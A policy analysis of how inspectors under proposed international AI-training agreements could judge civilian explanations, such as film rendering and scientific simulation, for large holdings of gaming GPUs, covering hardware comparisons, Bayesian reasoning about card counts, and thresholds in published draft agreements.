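# Civilian explanations for large holdings of gaming GPUs, and how inspectors could test them

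## What gaming GPUs are and why owning many of them is ambiguous

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Gaming GPUs are the ones shops sell to people who play video games. They can also render films, run scientific simulations, mine some cryptocurrencies and train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some owners run thousands of these GPUs.

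Owners ordinarily don't have to tell anyone which of these they do. That would change under an international agreement to limit the training of AI models, such as those several research groups have proposed. Inspectors who found a warehouse of gaming cards would then have to decide whether to believe the owner's explanation, and counting the cards would help them little.

### Why one chip does so many jobs

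An ordinary computer's central processor has a modest number of powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions. A GPU has thousands of weaker cores, and groups of them apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to graphics. Until 2006 NVIDIA, which dominates the market, built separate circuits for different stages of drawing an image. It then replaced them with a pool of identical cores that could do a wider range of work. Each core's basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a third.

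GPUs suit work that splits into many similar calculations. In a game, the card uses the same short programs to recompute about eight million pixels on a high-resolution screen dozens of times a second. Film rendering traces rays of light through a scene, but it can spend minutes or hours on a frame, while a game has milliseconds. An airflow simulation divides space into cells and applies the same equations to each. A cryptocurrency miner runs guesses through a fixed function until one gives a valid result. Running an AI model mostly means multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and each entry of the result is a separate sum of products, so different cores can work on different entries.

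Since 2017 NVIDIA has also built specialized cores called tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single operation. Its gaming cards have them too. The GeForce RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card, has 21,760 general cores, 680 tensor cores and 170 ray-tracing cores, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip. Games use the tensor cores because they now generate many of their pixels with neural networks. One lighting technique in the white paper, the Neural Radiance Cache, even trains tiny neural networks on game data while the game runs. A card that is doing AI arithmetic, or even some training, may therefore just be running a game.

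### Training, inference and FLOP

Training produces a model. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, calculates how each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) contributed to the error, and changes them all slightly. It repeats this, often hundreds of thousands of times. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or draw a picture, without changing the parameters. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication. An agreement might restrict large training runs and leave inference unrestricted.

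Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication or addition. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or fragment of a word in the training text. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, and modern chips are rated at hundreds of trillions.

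### A gaming card beside an AI accelerator

AI accelerators are processors sold for AI work in data centres. The table compares the RTX 5090 with NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 accelerator that has become the standard point of comparison. The technical figures come from the white paper, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page and its specifications for the H100. NVIDIA gives no price for the H100, so that figure comes from the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The RTX 5090's launch price comes from PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*.

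| | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on 16-bit matrices | 209.5 trillion FLOP per second | about 990 trillion |
| Speed on 64-bit numbers, general cores | about 1.6 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB per second | 3,350 GB per second |
| Links between cards | PCI Express Gen 5 only | NVLink at 900 GB per second, plus PCI Express Gen 5 at 128 GB per second |
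| Form | two-slot card for a desktop computer | module for servers that hold four or eight |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W |
| Price | $1,999 at launch in 2025, about $5,000 in 2026 | $25,000 to $30,000 |

Advertised speeds are often higher than the ones in the table because makers often quote speeds for "sparse" matrices, in which half the entries are zero and the chip skips them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls this a recurring source of confusion. NVIDIA's headline figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the dense figure in the table. Its figure for the RTX 5090 is 3,352 trillion, which assumes 4-bit numbers as well as sparsity and is sixteen times the dense 16-bit speed. The gaming card runs at about a fifth of the H100's speed at dense 16-bit arithmetic, but the advertised figures make it look faster.

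People use that fifth to count different chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100. An RTX 5090 counts for about 0.21, so ten thousand of them count for about 2,100. This conversion is rough because it changes with the type of arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers and a less exact way of adding up the products, the gaming card reaches 838 trillion operations per second against 1,979 trillion for the H100, so ten thousand cards count for about 4,200. At full power, the gaming cards also draw nearly four times as much electricity as H100s for the same 16-bit arithmetic.

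Counting in H100-equivalents also ignores the links between cards, which matter more for training than for most of the lawful uses. Cards rendering different frames of a film need to exchange little data. When many cards train one model, each typically works on its own share of the batch, and all of them must then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link for this purpose. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) point out in *LLMQ* that recent gaming cards cannot even exchange data directly over the ordinary PCI Express connection. The data has to travel through the host computer.

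### Training on gaming cards in practice

Good software can recover much of this. LLMQ, a program by Schultheis and Alistarh, trains language models on gaming cards in a single machine. They calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 54 GB for its weights and training bookkeeping, far more than a mid-range gaming card holds. LLMQ can train that model on a single 16 GB card by keeping most of this data in the computer's ordinary memory and fetching each piece shortly before the card needs it. On four RTX 4090s, the previous generation's top card, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 51% of the cards' peak arithmetic speed. The same work on the L40S, a professional card, reached 29%.

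In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) used more than one machine to train the 2-billion-parameter model of the worked example above, first on 24 RTX 5090s and then on 96. The run took 17.6 days and 22,514 card-hours, which they estimate would cost about $6,900 to rent. The model comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Ten thousand cards could do the same arithmetic in a little over two hours if the work divided perfectly, but the links between cards would prevent that, and neither team tested anything near that number. The two projects show that gaming cards train small and medium-sized models well, but not how much speed a cluster of thousands would lose.

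The Tsinghua group was able to move from 24 cards to 96 with the help of Yanfu Investments, an investment firm that provided GPU computing resources. This was lawful, and the group thanks the firm on the first page of its paper. But an inspector who guessed what the GPUs were used for based on the firm's line of business would have been wrong.

### Counting chips or checking what they compute

Possession-based verification checks compliance by counting chips and tracking where they are, while use-based verification does so by establishing what the chips compute. Most proposals combine them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and monitoring what happens in the facilities that hold them. The first two tasks are about possession and the last is about use.

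Checking possession is reasonable when a chip has essentially one purpose. A building full of H100s is an AI data centre or something close to it, and an agreement can require monitoring of such buildings above some threshold of computing power. But even records of these chips are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Gaming cards pass through shops and distributors to far more buyers, and a perfect register of them would still not distinguish render farms from training clusters.

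This may be why most verification designs leave out gaming GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs for further research. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that proposed verification schemes generally do not cover consumer hardware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two jobs in checking how chips are used. Inspectors must check that an operator's declared uses are described accurately and comply with the rules. They must also rule out undeclared uses by accounting for all the computing at known sites and making sure that nobody has hidden sites or large scattered collections of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that states could eventually do both for high-end AI chips, though many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet.

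*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that it is nearly impossible to verify who uses American chips, and for what, once they are in China. That conclusion concerns exporters who have no right to enter the buildings where the chips are kept. Inspectors under an agreement would have that right, so the conclusion probably overstates the difficulty they would face, but it fairly describes how little anyone can learn from sales records alone.

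### Civilian cover

A civilian cover is a lawful use that an operator cites to explain why it holds cards that it also uses for forbidden training. It can take three forms, and each requires different evidence.

The claimed use may be wholly false. For example, a company might say it renders films when it has never rendered one. It would have to invent customers, contracts and output, and an inspector could discover the lie on any visit.

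A harder case is a business that has a real civilian use for its cards but also trains models on them. A studio might render during the day and train a model at night, or set aside a third of its cards for training. Its clients and invoices are real, so proof that it renders films would not settle whether it also trains models. The inspector has to check whether rendering accounts for all the hours the cards worked, which is the accounting that Baker and colleagues describe for known sites.

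The owner may also convert a lawful holding later. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one way around an agreement in which an actor stockpiles chips that are legal to own, builds them into clusters and then trains illegal models on them. An inspection before the conversion would find no violation, because none has happened yet. The owner may not even have planned the conversion when buying the cards. A single visit, however thorough, is therefore of little use against conversion, and inspectors would have to return or leave monitoring in place.

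### How large a stockpile could get

IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* is the fullest study of whether anyone could gather enough gaming cards to matter. It is undated, but it urges Congress to grant a budget request for fiscal year 2025 and describes GPT-5 as a future model, which places it in 2024. It covers China and US export controls, which largely exempted gaming cards, and its numbers are forecasts from simulations that run to 2035.

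The simulations cover three scenarios. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import gaming cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking tighter rules. IAPS thought this likely if controls on Chinese chip making largely worked and export policy stayed much as it was. In the "massive investment" scenario, buyers have broad access to the market and buy as many cards as they can. IAPS meant this as an upper bound and considered it implausible because the US government would react. In the "improved enforcement" scenario, legal supply shrinks and buyers have to rely partly on smuggling.

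IAPS concluded that a determined effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. It estimated that data centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Even so, the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. It would not be enough for a developer to keep up with the most advanced models, and would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

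Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a stockpile that could match it would now reproduce an old model. The speed gap between gaming and data-center GPUs has also widened quickly, as IAPS predicted. From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, dense 16-bit speed rose by 27%. From the H100 to its successor, the B200, it more than doubled, to 2,250 trillion FLOP per second according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). On paper, the B200 is almost eleven times as fast as the RTX 5090 and reads its memory about four and a half times as fast. These figures do not measure actual training speed, which IAPS was estimating, but a threefold gap now looks low for the newest chips.

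The price advantage has shrunk more. The study put high-end gaming cards at less than a tenth of the price of data centre GPUs and found them three to six times as cost-effective in theoretical performance. The RTX 5090 roughly matched that at launch, with about three times the H100's arithmetic performance per dollar. Then a memory shortage drove prices up. Club386's *Regular Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 cards sail beyond $5,090* reported an ordinary model at $5,169 in 2026, and The Next Web reported another at $4,982. At those prices, and with the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, the advantage nearly disappears. Luo and colleagues still chose the RTX 5090 for its cost, but they based that on rental rates. Anyone who bought cards before the shortage also paid the old price.

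Chinese buyers may also have less reason to turn to gaming GPUs, since Washington reopened a path in January 2026 for sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). This matters less for an agreement on training than for export controls, because someone evading inspectors does not need the cheapest or fastest chip. If inspectors watch accelerators but not gaming cards, a slower card could be worth the extra electricity.

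Aarne and Petrie doubt that large purchases of gaming GPUs would go unnoticed. They argue that an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs if it made some effort to limit their usefulness in large clusters and prevent any one actor from stockpiling them. Intelligence agencies and data centre inspections would quickly detect a state or large company using them at scale, and the purchases would become more obvious as one buyer's share of the market grew. This argument is persuasive for a secret hoard of a million cards, but less so for a few thousand that a studio or cloud gaming company bought openly and has an explanation for. Aarne and Petrie suggest that distributors might have to document, for a random sample of cards, that the buyers were ordinary consumers. This check would identify the studio at once, but the inspector would still have to find out what the studio does with the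 cards.

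## Why card counts cannot separate lawful from unlawful holdings

Arms control negotiators faced this kind of problem long before gaming cards existed. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks why states have managed to limit some such technologies but not others, and its answer helps explain why gaming cards are hard to control.

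### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe describe a technology by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, are produced differently, and are deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to be higher when each extra unit is cheap.

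States need closer monitoring to detect cheating when the uses are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is widespread, close monitoring also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector who checks a drone factory for armed drones also learns how the country makes its other drones. Combining the two variables gives four predictions, shown here with examples from the study.

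| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with a mix of verification measures | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Satellites after 1970, drones after 2006, cyber weapons: no agreements |

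Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them.

They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They knew how each episode had ended when they coded it, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The history of rockets is more persuasive, because rocket technology moved from one cell of the table to another. In the mid-1960s, the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans asked for on-site inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets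 had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

### Where gaming cards fall

Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that can only be components of a weapon, such as microprocessors, so their data do not cover graphics cards. They expected most of the excluded technologies to be both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They also separate military from civilian uses, whereas a limit on training could forbid a run by a private company with no military purpose. Their four tests of distinguishability still carry over easily.

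Counting gaming cards cannot separate lawful from unlawful holdings, because the cards that render films are physically identical to the cards that train models. Film renderers and model developers order them from the same distributors and put them in similar machines that need similar power and cooling, though an operator who trains one model across many machines has more use for a fast network. Switching a machine from rendering to training can be as quick as installing different software.

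Integration is harder to judge. Civilian use is wide, since millions of people own gaming cards. But Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces, and an inspector in an animation studio would mostly see unreleased films and client files. In this respect studios resemble the chemical industry, which matters to the economy but has only a narrow military role. States accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons, after companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Modern biotechnology has the same scores in the study (hard to distinguish, low military integration, high civilian integration), yet the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. The theory therefore predicts that gaming cards will be hard to monitor, but it doesn't settle whether states would refuse inspections. A government computing centre that runs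 weapons simulations would probably object much more than a studio.

For AI in general, Vaynman and Volpe expect the signs of military use to lie deep in the software, where states will not let rivals look. They suggest that agreements on such technologies should regulate behaviour rather than possession.

### What a count does to an inspector's estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the weakness of a card count precise. In terms of odds it reads:

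odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the operator is breaking the agreement, divided by the chance of seeing it if the operator is not. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and, even if it looks striking, should not change an inspector's estimate of whether the operator is complying.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the operators under review is training models unlawfully, and that lawful and unlawful operators are equally likely to own 5,000 cards. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. If an inspector finds 5,000 cards in an operator's warehouse, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that the operator is training models unlawfully is still 1%.

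Suppose an inspector can also test what the cards compute, and the test detects 95% of unlawful operators and wrongly flags 3% of lawful ones (its false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 3, or about 32. If 100 of 10,000 operators are unlawful, the test flags 95 of them and 297 of the 9,900 lawful ones. About 24% of the 392 flagged operators are therefore unlawful.

So a test that sounds very accurate still flags three innocent operators for every guilty one, because lawful operators are far more numerous. For a flagged operator to be more likely guilty than innocent, the test's false-positive rate would have to be below about 1%. The result also depends heavily on what share of operators are guilty to begin with, as the figures below, which are also illustrative, show.

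| Unlawful share beforehand | After finding many cards | After the test flags the operator | After the test clears the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1% | 24% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 78% | 0.6% |

The last column shows where such a test is most useful. Inspectors can set aside almost all operators and spend their time on the few hundred it flags, for instance by visiting them. If a second test had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, the probability that an operator flagged by both was cheating would be about 91%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. A studio that lawfully trains a small model to clean up its images might trip both tests for the same reason, in which case the second result would add little.

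A card count puts an upper limit on what an operator can do. At the speed the Tsinghua group reached with Puro-2B, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.3 million card-hours. Ten cards would need fifteen years, so an inspector can ignore anyone who has only ten and isn't working with others. A thousand cards would need about eight weeks if they worked as efficiently as the group's 96 did, which is optimistic. An inspector can therefore use a count to identify who could break the rule, and that would be enough if few lawful businesses had that many cards.

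Very large holdings might also be informative, but less so once operators know which counts make inspectors suspicious. If half of all unlawful operators had more than 50,000 cards, and only one lawful operator in twenty did, the likelihood ratio would be 10. Finding such a holding would then raise the probability that its operator is unlawful from 1% to about 9%. But unlawful operators who knew that inspectors were suspicious of 50,000 cards could buy only as many as an ordinary studio, or spread the cards over several businesses, which would push the ratio back towards 1.

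### How proposed agreements treat gaming cards

Like Koopmanschap and Barten, most verification researchers scope their work so that gaming cards don't come up. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so as to leave smaller activities alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a filter that inspectors could apply before looking at what any chips do. It would either label certain chips as AI chips, as US export controls do, and exclude facilities full of other chips, or exclude facilities with only a few AI chips. They warn that the filter may fail if a state trains one model across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

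One draft agreement does cover gaming cards, at least on a literal reading. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. It would separately ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

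Limits on training runs are hard to check without limits on hardware, so the draft also requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly based on how long such a cluster would take to break the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where runs start to require approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where they are prohibited. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that requires approval, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

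The draft defines AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI, but it also covers GPUs in general and other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they rely on total computing power instead. The agreement requires monitoring when an owner has enough chips that could be configured to train or run AI models.

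*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies a gap in this scheme. An evader could train one model across many sites, each small enough to stay unregistered, using methods that need only occasional data exchange over ordinary internet connections. Rahman's simulator of such networks, built from published experiments, indicates that two sites with 16 H100s each could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within two years on $1.6 million of hardware. For larger runs, the best hardware was often the A100, an older accelerator with a lot of memory for its speed. Fifty A100s stay just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, so each site can train a larger model.

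Rahman therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either limit would have to register. One sentence in the paper puts the registration threshold at 4,000 GB, but the recommendation and the table of countermeasures use 1,280 GB. Rahman estimates that with the change, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the revised definition and estimated that the cost would nearly double. These figures rest on extrapolation, since the experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency estimates used models of at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman also lists only data centre hardware, and nobody has shown that the same method of evasion works as well with sites full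 of gaming cards.

### How few cards it takes

How many gaming cards make up 16 H100-equivalents depends on the card and on how inspectors convert it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By that estimate, 16 H100s correspond to 48 to 160 gaming PCs.

The draft's definition gives two different limits for the RTX 5090. It sets an H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and by that measure the 76th RTX 5090 takes an owner over the limit. The draft also allows an alternative measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and is meant to put different number formats on one scale. By this measure, the RTX 5090 in its fastest 8-bit mode scores 42% of an H100, and the limit falls to 38 cards. The higher count seems closer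 to what Scher and colleagues intended, because at the Tsinghua group's measured rate, 76 cards would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the same time Scher and colleagues calculated for 16 H100s.

Gaming cards can reach the memory limit sooner. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so 40 of them hold exactly 1,280 GB and a 41st exceeds the limit. Whether that memory counts depends on the wording. The revised agreement refers to "accelerator memory", which would seem to include the memory on any card that counts as an AI chip. Rahman's paper and MIRI's explanation both refer to high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type that gaming cards don't have, and Rahman says explicitly that render farms with ordinary graphics memory fall well below the threshold. If the drafters mean the same, they should probably write it into the text, because 41 cards is a small number for a business. They cost about $82,000 at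 the launch price and about $205,000 at 2026 prices. Scher and colleagues defend their limit by pointing out that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 and that individuals rarely own so many.

An owner could not avoid the rule by keeping the cards in separate computers. Under the draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on something together. Forty-one artists' workstations in one office would count because they share a location, even if no cable connected them, and the draft gives three separate servers in one building as an example of a cluster. A render farm would also meet the third condition because its machines are networked to work on the same film. Read literally, that condition even covers volunteer projects that spread a scientific calculation over thousands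 of home PCs, though this is presumably unintended.

The Puro-2B run shows how the limits would apply to a real project. The group's first 24 cards amount to about 5 H100-equivalents and 768 GB, below both thresholds for a covered cluster. The 96 it finished with amount to about 20 H100-equivalents and 3,072 GB, above both. The run also exceeded 10²² FLOP. The university would have had to declare the cluster, hand over its training code and data for review, and wait for inspectors from two governments to approve a model of 2 billion parameters. If the group had stayed with 24 cards, it could have finished in about 39 days without owning a cluster that the agreement covers, though the run would still have needed approval.

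### Raising the limits

The simplest remedy is a limit so high that ordinary studios never reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the thresholds in published proposals and found that they vary enormously. Besides the MIRI draft, two of these proposals limit computing speed: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre. Both set a lower limit, above which an owner needs a licence, and an upper limit that nobody may exceed. The table converts the limits into numbers of RTX 5090s, based on the card's 16-bit speed.

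| Proposal | Limit (FLOP per second) | RTX 5090s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 76 |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ | about 480 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 10¹⁸ | about 4,800 |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10¹⁹ | about 48,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 10²⁰ | about 480,000 |

A licence requirement that starts at 4,800 cards would exempt nearly every small business and make a card count more informative, because fewer lawful operators would be above the limit. But 4,800 cards could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks if the work divided well among them, so the higher limit makes sense only to someone who considers such runs harmless. Aguirre's proposal is consistent in this respect, since it requires no licence for a run below 10²⁵ FLOP.

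High limits also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same models out of reach, a limit of 4,800 cards would have to drop to 1,600 after one year and to about 180 after three, which is low enough to cover the small studios again. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI methods as well as hardware. Without such restrictions, they expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

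### Registering every large holding

An agreement could instead keep the low limit and require everyone above it to register. Registration doesn't reveal what the cards compute, but failure to register can be evidence of cheating. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30% of unlawful operators fail to register and 2% of lawful ones forget. An unregistered holding then has a likelihood ratio of 15, and finding one raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 13%.

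Inspectors would first have to find the cards, and gaming cards are hard to find in holdings of the relevant size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect computing facilities above 10 megawatts. It takes roughly 17,000 RTX 5090s running at full power to draw that much. A site with 170 of them draws about 100 kilowatts, an ordinary load for a mid-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions. Sales records would help only partly. Under the MIRI draft, governments would be expected to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a customer who buys four RTX 5090s at a time stays below that.

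The draft would place a considerable burden on lawful owners. Governments would have to list the location, type and quantity of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the list at least every 90 days. Transfers would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken card would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since many companies already rent computing power this way, but it might be for an animation studio whose artists work on cards under their desks.

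The bigger weakness is that an operator with a good civilian cover has no reason to hide its cards. A studio that renders by day and trains AI models by night can register every card truthfully. In the example above, the chance that a registered holding is unlawful is about 0.7%, slightly lower than before registration. Registration does not replace the check, but it gives inspectors a list of places to visit and makes it harder to use dozens of small studios as sites in one distributed run.

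### Leaving gaming cards out

The opposite view is that gaming cards contribute too little to justify these checks. The cards' low speed and slow links support this view, as do IAPS's stockpile estimate and Aarne and Petrie's case for an exemption. A rule on gaming cards would also affect mostly innocent people, as the example with a 1% starting share suggests.

Whether an agreement can ignore gaming cards depends mainly on how much training it allows. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 100,000 RTX 5090s would take a year and a half to reach even if they lost no speed from working together. Very few buyers could assemble that many cards, and such a large purchase would attract attention. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a single business with a thousand cards could plausibly violate it. So an agreement as strict as the MIRI draft can't ignore gaming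 cards, but the more permissive proposals could exempt all but the largest holdings.

An agreement that does cover gaming GPUs can hardly avoid regulating behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe advise. Their main worry about this approach is that states which watch behaviour can respond only after the damage is done. That is less serious here because a training run takes time, and inspectors who can recognize one have a chance to stop it before it finishes. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about eight weeks on a thousand cards and about eleven days on five thousand. An annual inspection would probably miss either run.

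## Render farms, visual effects studios and scientific clusters

Film rendering and scientific simulation are the lawful uses that look most like a training run at a glance, because they keep racks of cards running unattended day and night for weeks. They differ from training in how the work is divided among the cards, how much memory it takes and what records it leaves. They also differ in scale, because very few people who render or simulate need thousands of cards.

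### How a GPU renders a frame

Most film-quality renderers use path tracing, which follows light backwards from the camera to its source. The renderer sends a ray through one pixel into the scene and finds the first surface it hits. It looks up the material there, picks a random direction from which light might have arrived, and follows a ray in that direction to the next surface. It repeats these steps until the path reaches a light, leaves the scene or contributes too little to matter. A single path gives a poor estimate of the pixel's colour, so the renderer averages hundreds. The remaining error is visible as grain, and halving it takes four times as many paths.

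A 4K frame rendered at 500 light paths per pixel needs about four billion paths, and each can be calculated independently. The textbook chapter *Mapping Path Tracing to the GPU*, from Physically Based Rendering, explains why this suits GPUs. A GPU may need tens of thousands of simultaneous calculations to be fully used, while a modern central processor (CPU) needs a few hundred at most. In the chapter's comparison, an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has about nine times the peak speed and memory bandwidth of a 32-core CPU of about the same price.

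Path tracing doesn't use all of that speed. A GPU typically runs calculations in groups of 32 that share each instruction. If some rays in a group hit glass and others hit cloth, the GPU has to run the code for both materials, and part of the group sits idle each time. In the worst case, the card runs at 1/32 of its full speed. Renderers limit the loss by splitting the work into stages and sorting the rays so that similar ones run together. Gaming cards also have ray-tracing cores, which find where a ray meets a surface directly in hardware. Padilla, Webster and Kim credit these cores with making path tracing increasingly practical for interactive programs (*Megakernel vs Wavefront GPU Path Tracing*, 2026).

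### Independent frames and the memory of one card

A 90-minute film has about 130,000 frames. A farm can render them in any order, and its cards do not need to communicate with each other. Super Renders Farm's *What Is a GPU Render Farm* describes the routine at one commercial operator. The customer uploads a packaged scene, a scheduler assigns frames to machines, and the finished images go to storage for the customer to download.

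The network can therefore be modest. An uncompressed 4K frame takes up about 66 MB, and the median frame took about 24 seconds in the production logs behind Super Renders Farm's *RTX 5090 in Production* (2026). At that pace, a card sends less than 3 MB a second once it has loaded the scene, so one gigabit link could serve about forty cards. Training needs far more bandwidth. At each step, a gigabit link would take about half a minute to carry one card's corrections to a 2-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter. Slow links don't rule out training, though, because the methods in Rahman's simulations exchange data only occasionally.

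Memory is the bigger constraint on rendering. Each card ordinarily needs the whole scene and can typically use only its own memory, so adding cards doesn't make room for a larger scene, as Blender's *GPU Rendering* explains. Cycles, the renderer built into the free 3D program Blender, can combine the memory of cards joined by NVLink, but the RTX 5090 lacks NVLink. Maxon's *When Redshift uses multiple GPUs, is their memory combined?* gives the same answer for Redshift, a commercial renderer. An 8K texture (an image that covers a surface) takes up 256 MB in Blender, so 125 of them would fill an RTX 5090's memory. Both programs can move the overflow into the computer's main memory, but this slows rendering.

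Most commercial jobs stay well below the card's memory limit. Among 57 Cycles jobs with memory readings on Super Renders Farm's RTX 5090 machine, the median used 5.6 GB, and nine in ten used no more than about 11.5 GB. The heaviest used 37.6 GB, more than the card holds.

Film scenes often need much more memory. *The Iray Light Transport Simulation and Rendering System* (2017) describes a renderer that keeps a full copy of the scene on every GPU, and says this is insufficient for visual effects. Disney's Hyperion renderer spreads its scenes over CPU machines with large memories, according to *Radiant Foam Rendering on a Graph Processor* (2026). In *Render at Scale*, Puget Systems, which builds both CPU and GPU machines, calls CPU rendering the backbone of many effects and animation studios because of its memory capacity, stability and scalability. Other studios buy workstation cards, which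 cost more than gaming cards but carry more memory.

A company that claims to render effects-heavy films on gaming cards alone should be able to explain how its scenes fit in the cards' memory. Claims to render advertising, motion graphics or architectural images are easier to believe because those scenes are usually smaller.

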